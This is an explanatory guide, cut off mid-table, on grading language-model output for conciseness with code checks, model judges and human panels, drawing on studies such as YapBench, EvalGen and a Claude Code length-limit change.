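# Using language models to judge qualities that code cannot check, such as conciseness

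## Code checks, model judges and human graders

A company that builds a product on a language model needs some way to grade the model's output. Some requirements are easy to grade. Suppose an online shop uses a model to answer customers' emails, and every reply about a delivery must contain the order number. A few lines of code can search these replies for the number and fail any that lack it. A test like this, which applies fixed rules, is called a code check (programmers also call it an assertion).

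Suppose the shop also wants its replies to be concise. A customer asks when order 48213 will arrive. The reply gives the number and the day, then explains how the courier sorts parcels, mentions that the customer can track the order online, and apologises for any inconvenience. It passes the code check, but that check doesn't measure conciseness. The explanation of parcel sorting is surely unnecessary, but this customer may need the tracking page, and searching for a phrase can't settle whether they do. A word count helps only a little, because a reply's length doesn't determine how much of it is padding.

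For questions like this, developers can ask people or another language model to grade the first model's output. The grading model is called a judge, and researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

### Three kinds of grader

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from January 2026, compares code, judges and people as graders. An "eval", or evaluation, is a test that gives an AI system an input and then grades the output. The main points of the comparison are these:

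| Grader | Strengths | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Fast, cheap and easy to debug; same result every time | Fails good answers that do not fit the expected pattern; misses nuance |
| Judge | Copes with nuance and open-ended text; can grade large numbers of outputs | Grades can vary from run to run; costs more than code; needs checking against people |
| People | The standard for checking judges; close to what expert users think | Slow and expensive; often requires experts |

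Rigid code checks can seriously distort a result. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected 96.12, which any person would accept, because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After the team fixed the faults and made the software around the model less restrictive, the score rose to 95%. The rounding rule accounts for only part of that increase, and how large a part is unknown.

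Anthropic recommends using code where possible, model judges where code will not work or the developer needs more flexibility, and human graders sparingly, for added validation. One evaluation often combines these methods. Anthropic's guide describes a test for an assistant that handles refunds, in which code checks that the ticket was closed, the refund was completed and the conversation took no more than ten turns, while a judge grades whether the assistant showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. *Judges*, a page in an online primer on model behaviour, similarly says that code can measure a reply's length, while a judge can assess whether a short reply is terse or incomplete.

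Anthropic first developed Claude Code, its programming assistant, using feedback from staff and outside users. It later added evaluations, first for narrow areas such as concision and file editing, then for harder ones such as over-engineering. Anthropic does not report which kind of grader it used for concision or how well that grader worked, so the case shows little more than demand for such a measure. The guide gives more detail about Descript, which makes video-editing software. Descript moved from manual grading to model judges, but its product team defines the criteria and people still check the judges' grades periodically.

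### What a judge receives and returns

A judge is usually an ordinary language model with a special prompt. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) adopts a general description of a judge's inputs and outputs. The inputs are the type of grading, the criteria, the item to grade and, optionally, a reference answer. The output is a result, such as a score or a label, sometimes with an explanation or suggestions for improvement. In the shop's case, the judge would receive the customer's email, the reply and a criterion, which is a written statement of the one quality to be judged. It might return "2 out of 5" and the explanation that the customer didn't need the passage on parcel sorting.

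Grading takes two basic forms. In pointwise grading, the judge grades one output by itself, following an instruction such as "Rate the conciseness of this reply from 1 to 5." In pairwise grading, the judge compares two outputs and picks the better one, answering a question such as "Which of these replies is more concise, A or B?" Either form can come with a rubric, which is the full grading instruction, including the criteria, the scale, examples and rules for hard cases. A one-line rubric for the shop might read, "Pass the reply only if every sentence answers the question or helps the customer act." The choice between pointwise and pairwise grading can change the grades.

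*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes the full text of two prompts for model judges. The pointwise prompt asks the model to act as an impartial judge, names six factors to consider, and requests a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. The rating must be in double square brackets so that a program can find it. The user's question and the answer follow these instructions. The pairwise prompt includes a second answer, allows a tie, and tells the model to ignore the order and length of the answers.

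The six factors are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Conciseness is not among them, and grading on level of detail may well favor longer replies. A developer who used the prompt unchanged would get a grade for general quality and could learn very little from it about whether the shop's replies were too long.

Commercial tools offer both code checks and model judges. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI graders* lists a string check, a code check that compares the output with a reference text and returns pass or fail. It also lists two kinds of model judge. One sorts text into categories and passes or fails it based on the category, and the other returns a number between 0 and 1. OpenAI's version of the numerical judge also returns a list of reasoning steps, each with a description and a conclusion.

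Anthropic advises developers to let a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, but OpenAI's numerical grader converts any output that is not a number to 0. An "Unknown" would presumably enter the average as a zero, and a developer who did not read the individual grades might assume the reply was bad.

### How judges came into use

Before language models could judge text, researchers who wanted to grade it automatically mostly counted the words it shared with a reference answer. BLEU (2002) scores a machine translation by how many of its words and short phrases also occur in a human translation. ROUGE (2004) applies a similar idea to summaries. Both scores rely on good answers resembling the reference, which is a reasonable assumption for translation but much less so for conversation.

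*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with an exchange in which one friend suggests seeing a film. In the recorded reply, the other friend refuses and asks for something more active. A model's reply, which accepts the suggestion and mentions a new film about Turing, is sensible but has a BLEU score of 0.

The same researchers compared several such scores with people's ratings of replies. On conversations from Twitter, the best word-overlap score, a version of BLEU, had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. ROUGE had a correlation of 0.12. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, none of the scores had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings. The human ratings were consistent, though. When the researchers split the raters into two groups, the groups'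 ratings correlated at about 0.95.

In the same study, Twitter replies whose length differed from the reference by more than about six words averaged 0.10 on the simplest form of BLEU, against 0.17 for replies closer to the reference in length. People rated the two sets almost the same (2.57 and 2.66), so they did not seem to mind the difference in length that BLEU penalised.

Zheng and colleagues tried using a language model instead of word counts to judge answers. Six chatbots answered 80 two-part questions. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, and GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, voted on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. On the first part of the questions, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were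 66% and 63%.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the 85% figure has other limits. It leaves out roughly a third of the comparisons, those with a tie or in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped. Two graders voting at random would agree on half of the remainder, which is why later work prefers measures that subtract chance agreement. Agreement also rose from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs, and two drafts of the same shop email, one slightly wordier than the other, are much more like the closely matched pairs. Finally, the votes measured overall preference, which combines accuracy, relevance and every other quality.

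The use of language models as judges has spread quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 research papers on text generation from four conferences. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used a model judge. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. BLEU and ROUGE also remain in wide use. Of the 679 papers that used a judge, only 254 (37%) explicitly compared its grades with people's. In a subset of papers that the researchers read by hand, judges' grades correlated fairly well with people's on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4. Conciseness is a similarly narrow quality, so a judge's agreement with people on overall quality is weak evidence that it can grade conciseness.

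Tests of current models are more encouraging, though they too concern other qualities. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences under a range of prompts and scales. On a seven-point scale, the judges' average ratings differed from those of independent human raters by a mean of 0.11 points. The models also marked answers to hard factual questions, given the correct answer, and were right 96.5% of the time. This result is weaker evidence than the sentiment and toxicity ratings, because people decided the right verdict for only 47 of the 600 questions. For the other 553, the verdict counted as right was the one that at least 90% of the judge set-ups had reached.

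### Reliability and validity

If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too heavy, a person who weighs 70 kilos will see 72 every time. The scale is reliable because repeated weighings give the same result, even though its readings are not valid measures of the person's weight.

For graders, reliability is how far repeated or independent gradings give the same result, and validity is how far a grade measures the quality it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues write that random error undermines reliability and systematic error undermines validity. A developer can reduce random error by running the judge several times and averaging the grades, but averaging does not reduce systematic error, just as the average of a hundred weighings on the faulty scale would still be 72.

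A judge's systematic errors are also likely to be harder to correct than the scale's. Anyone who knows that the scale reads two kilos too high can subtract them, and even without the correction it will rank people correctly by weight. But if a judge of conciseness actually responds to shortness, it will grade a crisp, complete reply correctly and give equally high marks to one that leaves out the delivery date. No single correction fixes both grades, and the ranking is wrong too.

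Reliability without validity occurs in practice. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, compared three model judges with three human annotators. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another more than the annotators did, with coefficients of 0.41 and 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly, at 0.16 to 0.33, with the average of the human scores. The researchers conclude that the judges shared a pattern of their own. That may be right, but the annotators agreed so little that their average is a poor standard, and noise in their scores could explain some of the weak correlation. The judges also differed in severity, with DeepSeek V4 Pro the most lenient on conciseness.

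*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests validity by editing the text and checking whether the verdict changes when, and only when, the relevant quality does. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and human annotators determined which edits made a real difference. At a comparable setting, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Stability alone is weak evidence of validity, because a judge that gave every text the same grade would also keep its verdict after every harmless edit. To test a conciseness judge in the same way, one could reword a reply without adding anything, then add a sentence that the customer does not need, and check which edit changes the grade.

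A developer who wants to measure conciseness naturally starts with code, which can check some things with little effort. For the rest, somebody has to write down what counts as concise and decide how to put the question to the judge. The next step is to test the judge for length preference, a tendency to favour longer outputs when the extra text adds nothing, because this fault would make it useless for judging conciseness. Only a judge that passes the test is worth the expense of a panel, a particular group of people who grade the same outputs. The developer can then validate the judge, which means measuring how far its grades agree with the panel's, and work out how much that agreement proves.

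## What code can check about conciseness

A customer asks an online shop whether she can return headphones she has already opened. The shop takes opened headphones back within 30 days if they are in their original box. The table below shows four replies a model might give. The third column shows the result of a code check that fails any reply longer than 20 words. The last column shows the verdict of a person who knows the shop's rule and wants a complete reply without padding.

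| Reply | Words | 20-word limit | Person's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Yes, you can return them within 30 days." | 8 | Pass | Fail: leaves out the box |
| B. "Yes, you can return them within 30 days, in their original box." | 12 | Pass | Pass |
| C. "Great question! We're happy to help. Yes, you can, within 30 days." | 12 | Pass | Fail: half filler, and leaves out the box |
| D. "Thank you for getting in touch about your headphones. We know how important it is to choose the right pair. Yes, you can return them within 30 days, in their original box. We hope this answers your question, and we look forward to serving you again soon." | 47 | Fail | Fail: 35 words of padding |

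The word limit gives the right result for B and D but the wrong one for A and C. Passing A is probably the worse mistake, because a customer who reads it may throw the box away and lose her refund. Lowering the limit to ten words would make the results worse, because only A would pass. The developer could catch A by adding a ten-word minimum, but no word-count rule can separate B from C, because both are 12 words long.

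Other code checks can. The developer could search for "Great question" and "happy to help", which would catch C, and require "30 days" and "box" in every reply about opened headphones, which would catch A as well. Such checks cost almost nothing to run and are worth having. But the search for filler misses a reply that opens with "Thanks so much for reaching out", and the required words would let through "Yes, for 30 days, and you won't need the box", which is wrong. The developer also has to know what a full answer contains, and would need a new list of required words for a question about a broken kettle.

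Now suppose the customer hasn't bought the headphones yet and asks only, "Yes or no, do you take them back once I've opened them?" The reply "Yes" answers her. Reply B, which was the best of the four, now has 11 words she didn't ask for.

### Why conciseness resists code

A program can check whether a reply contains an order number from the reply alone. Conciseness also depends on the request and the reader. A customer who mentions that she has thrown the box away most needs to hear about the box, while an employee who has forgotten how long the return period lasts needs only the number of days. A program could also take the request as input, but it would still have to work out what the request calls for.

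A reply can also be too short or too long. A grading prompt in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) scores verbosity from 0 to 4, where 2 is best. A response far too terse for the question gets 0, and one full of repetition or filler gets 4. To apply this scale with a word count, a developer would need to know the right length for each question.

Conciseness also depends on what the reader would lose if words were removed, which is difficult for code to judge. If "in their original box" were cut from reply B, the reply would still read well, but the customer might lose her refund. She would lose nothing useful if "We're happy to help" were cut from reply C. Code can delete either four-word phrase equally easily, but deciding whether the loss matters requires understanding the reply. *ConCISE* (2025), a measure based on removing words, uses a language model to make that decision.

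Replies with different wording can be equally concise. "You have 30 days. Keep the box" would serve the customer about as well as B, but shares few words with it. A program that compared replies with a stored answer would give low scores to good replies, much as BLEU gave 0 to a sensible reply about seeing a film.

Tone, tact and clarity are hard to check for the same reasons. A joke that suits a customer ordering party hats would be tactless in a reply about a funeral wreath, even if the wording were identical. Code can still count parts of these qualities:

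- **Tone:** exclamation marks, emoji and words on a list of slang.
- **Tact:** set phrases that the shop never wants to use, such as "as I already told you".
- **Clarity:** the length of sentences, the share of uncommon words and any abbreviations that the reply doesn't explain.

A reply can do well on all these measures and still be bad. "You should have read the label" is short, plain and free of slang, but most customers would dislike receiving it. *Judges* suggests dividing the work between code and a judge. For example, code counts the passages in bold, and the judge decides whether the bold type helped.

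### YapBench

Code does better if people settle the right answer in advance. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, took this approach in a benchmark called YapBench. It has 304 English prompts, each with a baseline, which is the briefest response that is right, easy to understand and enough for most users. The prompts belong to three categories:

- **Unclear input (60 prompts).** The user sends only "help", an emoji or the number 42. The baseline is a brief request for clarification, or an acknowledgement such as "OK."
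- **Simple facts (126 prompts).** The user asks, for instance, who wrote *1984*, and the baseline is "George Orwell".
- **One-line coding tasks (118 prompts).** The user asks for something like a command to count the lines in a file. The baseline is the command by itself.

The score for a response is its excess length in characters:

score = max(0, response length − baseline length)

If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the baseline is "Paris", the baseline length is 5 characters. The response "The capital of France is Paris." has 31, so it scores 31 − 5 = 26. The response "Paris" scores 0, which is the best possible score.

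The researchers measure length in characters rather than tokens, the units a model processes, because different models divide text into tokens differently. They don't count formatting marks or any reasoning that the user doesn't see. For each model, they take the median score in each category, which limits the effect of a few very long responses, and then average the three medians to get an overall index.

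They tested 62 models, some of them both with and without a reasoning mode, which made 76 configurations. These are some of the results, in excess characters:

| Model | Unclear input | Simple facts | One-line coding | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (best) | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
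| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| GLM-4.5 (worst) | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

The overall index doesn't show which kinds of prompt make a model wordy. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 have almost the same index, but Grok was brief with unclear input and wordy on factual questions, while GPT-5 did the reverse. When a user sent only "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams, molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson. On coding tasks, the excess often came from headings and explanations around a single command.

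GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models in the test, got the best score. Among the 57 models with a known release date, newer ones tended to be wordier, but the correlation was weak (0.21). Reasoning modes had no consistent effect on the length of the visible answer. Turning reasoning on hardly changed Claude Opus 4.5's index, lowered DeepSeek V3.2's from 426 to 215, and raised Qwen-Plus's from 267 to 800. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the ranking now matters less than the method.

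Borisov and colleagues also estimated the cost of the extra text. It was highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at $2.71 per 1,000 prompts. That is small for most companies, but the total grows with use, and the estimate doesn't include the reader's time.

YapBench doesn't check whether a response is correct. The researchers reason that almost any chatbot can answer the factual and coding prompts, which is fair for comparing ordinary chatbots. But the four-character answer "Rome" to the question about France scores 0, the best possible score, and so does an empty response to any prompt. A developer who trained a model to lower its score would therefore need a separate test of correctness. The researchers plan to add prompts that call for detailed responses, so that the benchmark doesn't reward models for being too brief.

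The more basic limit is that the formula needs an agreed baseline. The researchers shortened each baseline until any further cut would make it wrong or unclear, and they rewrote or dropped prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing. They admit that some subjectivity remains. For example, their paper gives the freezing point of water as "0°C" in one list of baselines and as "0" in a worked example.

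The disagreement would be much larger with the headphones. One manager at the shop might choose reply B as the baseline, a second might choose "You have 30 days. Keep the box." and a third might think that "Yes" is enough and the customer can look up the rest. Reply B has 63 characters, so its excess would be 0 for the first manager, 32 for the second and 60 for the third. The subtraction is exact each time, but the score depends mostly on who chose the baseline.

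Dropping every prompt that causes this kind of dispute makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also removes most of what a shop's customers write about. A developer can still use the method for the simplest requests, such as opening hours or a delivery date, by writing a baseline for each.

### Scoring repetition

A different approach does without a baseline and looks for repetition inside the text. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StrategyBench*, asked models to study a few solved problems and write down a general strategy for solving others like them. To measure how concise each strategy was, they compared every sentence in it with every other sentence:

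conciseness = 1 − the mean similarity of all pairs of sentences

In symbols, for a text with *m* sentences *u*₁ to *u*ₘ, the formula is

1 − [2 / (*m*(*m* − 1))] × Σ sim(*u*ᵢ, *u*ⱼ)

where the sum covers each pair once. The similarity of two sentences is a number for how close they are in meaning, with 1 for the same meaning. Programs usually calculate it by turning each sentence into a list of numbers with a small language model and comparing the lists. The method therefore goes beyond counting words, but nobody has to write a criterion or ask a judge for a verdict.

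Suppose a reply consists of "You have 30 days to return them" and "Keep the original box", which have a similarity of 0.3. (The similarities in this example are invented.) The reply's conciseness is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Adding "Our returns period is 30 days", which has a similarity of 0.9 with the first sentence and 0.3 with the second, raises the mean similarity of the three pairs to (0.3 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.5. The score drops to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the formula penalizes the repetition even though the wording is different.

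Suppose the added sentence is instead "Our founder opened her first shop in 1987". It has nothing to do with returns, so its similarity with each of the other two might be 0.1. The mean is now (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.17, and the score rises to 0.83. Adding a useless sentence makes the reply count as more concise, because the score rises as mean similarity falls, and irrelevant sentences tend to differ from relevant ones.

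The formula also gives any one-sentence text a score of 1, so a writer could get that score for reply D by joining its sentences with commas. Two necessary sentences about the same subject, such as one on the deadline for returns and one on the deadline for refunds, may lower the score because they resemble each other.

In Tan and colleagues' results, the conciseness scores hardly vary, with strategies from four sizes of the same model averaging between 90.0 and 93.0 out of 100. When the researchers gave the model 30 solved problems to study instead of one, conciseness fell from 92.7 to 89.8, but the share of new problems that a second model solved with the strategy rose from 17% to 25%. They attribute this to the strategies becoming more detailed. If they are right, some of the text that lowered the conciseness score was useful. They don't report comparing the score with people's ratings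 of conciseness, so it is safest to treat the score as a detector of repetition.

### What length limits do to answers

Many developers put a length limit in a model's instructions. Code can check exactly whether the answers stay within the limit, but it is harder to find out how the limit affected them in other ways.

Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Say Less, Mean Better*, asked three small open models 330 questions, with and without an instruction to give a complete answer in about 200 words. The instruction reduced the amount of text by 45%. They then used a fixed rule to find answers that broke off mid-sentence or left something, such as a block of code, unclosed. With the instruction, the share of these answers fell from 5.7% to 0.6%. The rule matched a person's judgment on all 96 answers in a sample, so code can detect this kind of unfinished answer.

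The researchers used a judge to find answers that ended properly but left out something the user had asked for. Counting both kinds of fault, it found 14.7% of answers incomplete without the instruction and 22.0% with it. That would be a serious decline, but the judge was not very good at spotting missing content. It reported too many gaps, and its agreement with the human reading on that point was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the increase may also come from the judge's bias toward longer answers, which a later section discusses. The shorter answers may have lost content, but these figures can't establish how much.

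The same limit can also be too high. When the researchers combined the 200-word instruction with a mechanism for stopping the model early, an answer to a mathematics question grew from 183 tokens to 260. They attribute this to the fixed target, which allowed a longer answer than the question needed. This was a single question, so it is little more than an illustration.

How short an answer can be without losing accuracy depends on the task. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested word limits on 115 benchmark problems on which large models had done worse than small ones. The limit was 50 words for mathematics and ten for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose by 26 percentage points overall, but their disadvantage on the reading questions grew slightly, from 23.5 points to 24.3. Hakim suggests that these questions require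 a model to combine several sentences of a passage, so the extra words were useful. The overall gain probably overstates the benefit of brevity, because Hakim chose problems on which large models had already done badly and almost any change might have helped. The models are also fairly old. Still, the difference between tasks is a reason to doubt that one limit will suit them all.

In April 2026, Anthropic ran into trouble with a length limit in its programming assistant, Claude Code. Its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, so the company instructed it to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, "unless the task requires more detail". The instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's request. A tool call is an action the model takes outside the conversation, such as editing a file or running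 a command.

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company released the change on 16 April after several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. Users had been complaining about the assistant's quality, partly because of two unrelated changes made in March. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

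A program could easily have confirmed that the model was keeping to 25 words, but it couldn't have applied the exception for tasks that require more detail, which needs the same judgement as the headphones question. Anthropic also writes that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it "smarter on hard problems", so text that is of little use to the reader may help the model do the task, a possibility that doesn't come up with the shop's emails. If so, judging each sentence only by whether the reader needs it would overlook that cutting it could make the model do the task less well.

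Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation that showed the drop or say what graders it used, so the fault may have shown up in a code check, such as whether a program ran correctly, or in a judge's grades. It also doesn't say whether the 3% is in percentage points or a proportion of the earlier score. Anthropic writes that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but doesn't separate their effects. The limit was probably harmful, since Anthropic tested removing it and then withdrew it, but it's uncertain how much of the drop it caused on its own.

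Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release changes gradually if they might make the model less capable. In July 2026, it removed over 80% of the system prompt for its more advanced models, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*.

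## Writing down what counts as concise

Suppose the customer with the opened headphones gets this answer: "Yes, within 30 days, in the original box. We refund the card you paid with, usually within five working days of receiving the parcel." Whether it is concise depends on the definition. The table applies three definitions to it for two customers. One asked only whether she could return the headphones, and the other also asked how and when she would get her money back.

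| Definition of concise | Asked only about returning | Also asked about the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Few words (limit of 20) | Fail: 24 words | Fail: 24 words |
| No removable words | Pass: every phrase adds a fact | Pass: every phrase adds a fact |
| No more than this reader needs | Fail: she didn't ask about the refund | Pass |

*ConCISE* uses the definition based on removable words, which counts an answer as concise if removing any word would harm its meaning or accuracy. This rules out greetings and repetition, even in a short reply. But it treats every fact as worth keeping, so it would keep "Our founder opened her first shop in 1987". The paper also acknowledges that what counts as essential varies by field. A regulatory disclosure, for example, may look redundant but still have to stay. The paper's human raters saw the question and judged whether the answer conveyed only what was necessary,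 which is closer to the definition based on the reader's needs than to the paper's own.

The shop cares about the reader's needs, but a grader can apply that definition only if it is told who the reader is and what she asked. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025), a rubric for grading explanations, requires evaluators to establish the task, the audience and the goal before they grade anything. The conciseness prompt in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) gives the judge the response without the request, so the judge couldn't tell the two customers apart.

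The shop's first criterion might be the one-line rubric from earlier: "Pass the reply only if every sentence answers the question or helps the customer act." This rubric is ambiguous in some cases and too strict in others. It is unclear whether knowing which card the shop will refund helps the customer act. The rubric would also fail a reply that apologizes for a lost parcel, though many customers would miss the apology if it were left out.

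### Criteria drift

People often discover such gaps only once they start grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched this happen with EvalGen, a tool they built to help developers write checks for a model's outputs. It works like this:

1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria. The developer edits them, adds or deletes some, and chooses code or a judge for each.
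2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion.
3. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches those marks. It then reports how many bad outputs the checks catch and how many good ones they wrongly fail.

The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic system. On 100 product descriptions, letting a person choose the criteria reduced the number of checks from nine to four and raised the share of bad outputs caught from 49% to 73%. Both sets of checks wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On summaries of medical calls, EvalGen used three checks instead of five and caught the same share of bad outputs, 33%.

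They then recruited nine people who built products on language models, including software engineers, startup executives and consultants. Their task was to write checks for a system that used GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked. Seven started with criteria, and two chose to grade some outputs first.

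Grading changed participants' criteria in two ways. Five of the nine participants added criteria when they came across a new kind of fault, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most were. Another had ruled out hashtags, then saw outputs that turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to decide whether the rule covered those too. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades, while one twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with grades already given.

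Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their criteria. They conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before looking at outputs, because some criteria depend on what the model produces. For example, a developer is unlikely to write a rule about "Nike" without the hash sign until a model outputs it that way.

Nine people spending 40 minutes on somebody else's task is weak evidence that anything is "impossible". They might have settled on stable criteria after another hour. The researchers doubt this because the participants were adapting their criteria to particular outputs. They also point out that courts never fully settle their criteria. The study is convincing evidence that a first version of the criteria rarely survives, but much weaker evidence that later versions keep changing.

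The participants may have moved from "all" to "most" because they realised that their rule was stricter than they wanted, or because they had got used to the model's mistakes and lowered their standard. A shop manager who has read 40 padded replies could easily start to find padding normal. One safeguard is to relax a rule only for a reason that concerns the customer, such as "people with a lost parcel expect an apology", and never because the model keeps breaking it.

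### Later evidence

Other small studies found much the same. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues interviewed eight practitioners who used a judge to choose the best model for writing news headlines. They said they needed several rounds to word their criteria, and one struggled because he had to define them before seeing any headlines. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed a chatbot's draft rubric and made the criteria more descriptive, but found further disagreements when they compared the chatbot's outputs with the judge's scores. Even so, *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) lists several evaluation tools that require users to specify their criteria at the start.

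None of these studies measured how much people's grades change over time. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) measured this for ratings of research ideas. In that study, 63 researchers rated the same idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without being told it would come up again. Their ratings of overall quality had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. For clarity, probably the criterion closest to conciseness, reliability was 0.28, with a wide margin of error (0.02 to 0.54).

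This looks more like inconsistency than drift, despite the paper's title. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, and the weight people gave to each criterion stayed stable. A developer who revises a criterion and regrades the same replies can therefore expect some grades to change for reasons unrelated to the revision.

### Why a moving criterion spoils validation

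If the criterion changes while people are labelling replies for validation, their early and late labels measure different things.

Suppose the shop's manager grades 100 replies. Ten of the first 50 contain a short apology and no other unnecessary text, and so do ten of the last 50. She fails the first ten because apologies don't help the customer act. Halfway through, she decides that a short apology is fine, and she passes the other ten. The developer writes the new rule into the judge's rubric, and the judge follows it perfectly. It still disagrees with the manager on the ten replies she failed under the old rule. Those disagreements would look like the judge's errors, and a developer who tried to correct them would make the judge worse.

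### Settling and freezing the wording

The remedy is to let the criterion change while change is cheap, then stop. Shankar and colleagues suggest having people reassess outputs after a criterion changes, much as teachers revise a marking scheme and regrade. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, a set of guidelines for using judges, recommend a small pilot before full-scale grading. Put together, and with a fresh batch for validation, the advice comes to this:

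1. Collect a first batch of perhaps 40 replies, some chosen at random and some because they look hard to grade.
2. Grade them with the first version of the criterion, and write a short reason for every fail and every hesitation.
3. Revise the criterion to cover the cases that caused trouble.
4. Regrade the whole batch with the new wording, without looking at the old grades. If new problems appear, revise and regrade again.
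5. Ask a second person, who had no part in the wording, to grade the batch alone.
6. Freeze the wording. Save it with a date and a record of what changed.
7. Label a fresh batch with the frozen wording, and use only those labels to validate the judge.

The developer needs a fresh batch of replies because they fitted the wording to the first batch. A rule written after reading four apologies will work well on those four, so new replies are needed to test whether it works in general.

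It's best to decide in advance when to stop revising the criteria. One possible rule is to stop when a full round of regrading leads to no change in their wording. Waiting until no grade changes would be a mistake, because people don't grade that consistently. Chehbouni and colleagues ask developers to report how they changed the criteria and why they stopped, and note that what counts as good enough depends on the task.

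The fresh batch may still contain a new kind of reply. If it does, the grader should apply the frozen wording as well as possible and note the problem. If the wording clearly fails, the developer has to revise it and label another fresh batch, because even a small edit can undo a validation, as a later section explains.

It is worth having someone who didn't write the criterion try it, because they have to rely on its wording rather than on a memory of what each phrase was supposed to mean. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* reduced 43 criteria for hospital discharge summaries to 12 items, then had five physicians who had not helped develop the items try them on 20 summaries.

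### Separating conciseness from completeness

The reply "Yes, you can return them within 30 days" has no padding but doesn't mention the box. If a conciseness criterion also penalises omissions, a failing grade could mean that the reply is too long or that it leaves something out, and the developer won't know which problem to fix.

Anthropic advises using a separate judge for each quality. The Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which human raters use to score medical notes, has separate items for "thorough" and "succinct", each scored from 1 to 5. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* applied it to AI-written notes. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues first check whether an explanation has all its necessary parts, and grade its quality only if it does.

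For the shop, one list of needed facts can serve both the completeness and conciseness criteria. For the customer who asked only about returning, the needed facts are "yes", "30 days" and "the original box". A reply is complete if it includes all three and concise if it includes nothing else. It should have to meet both criteria, because "Yes" alone would get full marks for conciseness.

For common questions, the shop can write the list once. For unusual ones, the judge has to work it out from the customer's email and the shop's rules, and may get it wrong.

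### Anchoring a scale

Some developers want a score instead of a pass or fail. An anchored scale describes what every score means. The prompt in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* uses a scale from 0 to 5 but describes only the two ends. A 5 is for a message without unnecessary verbosity, and a 0 is for one that is overly wordy or has redundant details. Each grader has to decide what a 2 or a 3 means.

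Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, reproduce an anchored scale for verbosity, on which a low score means a short response:

| Score | Name | Description, abridged |
|---|---|---|
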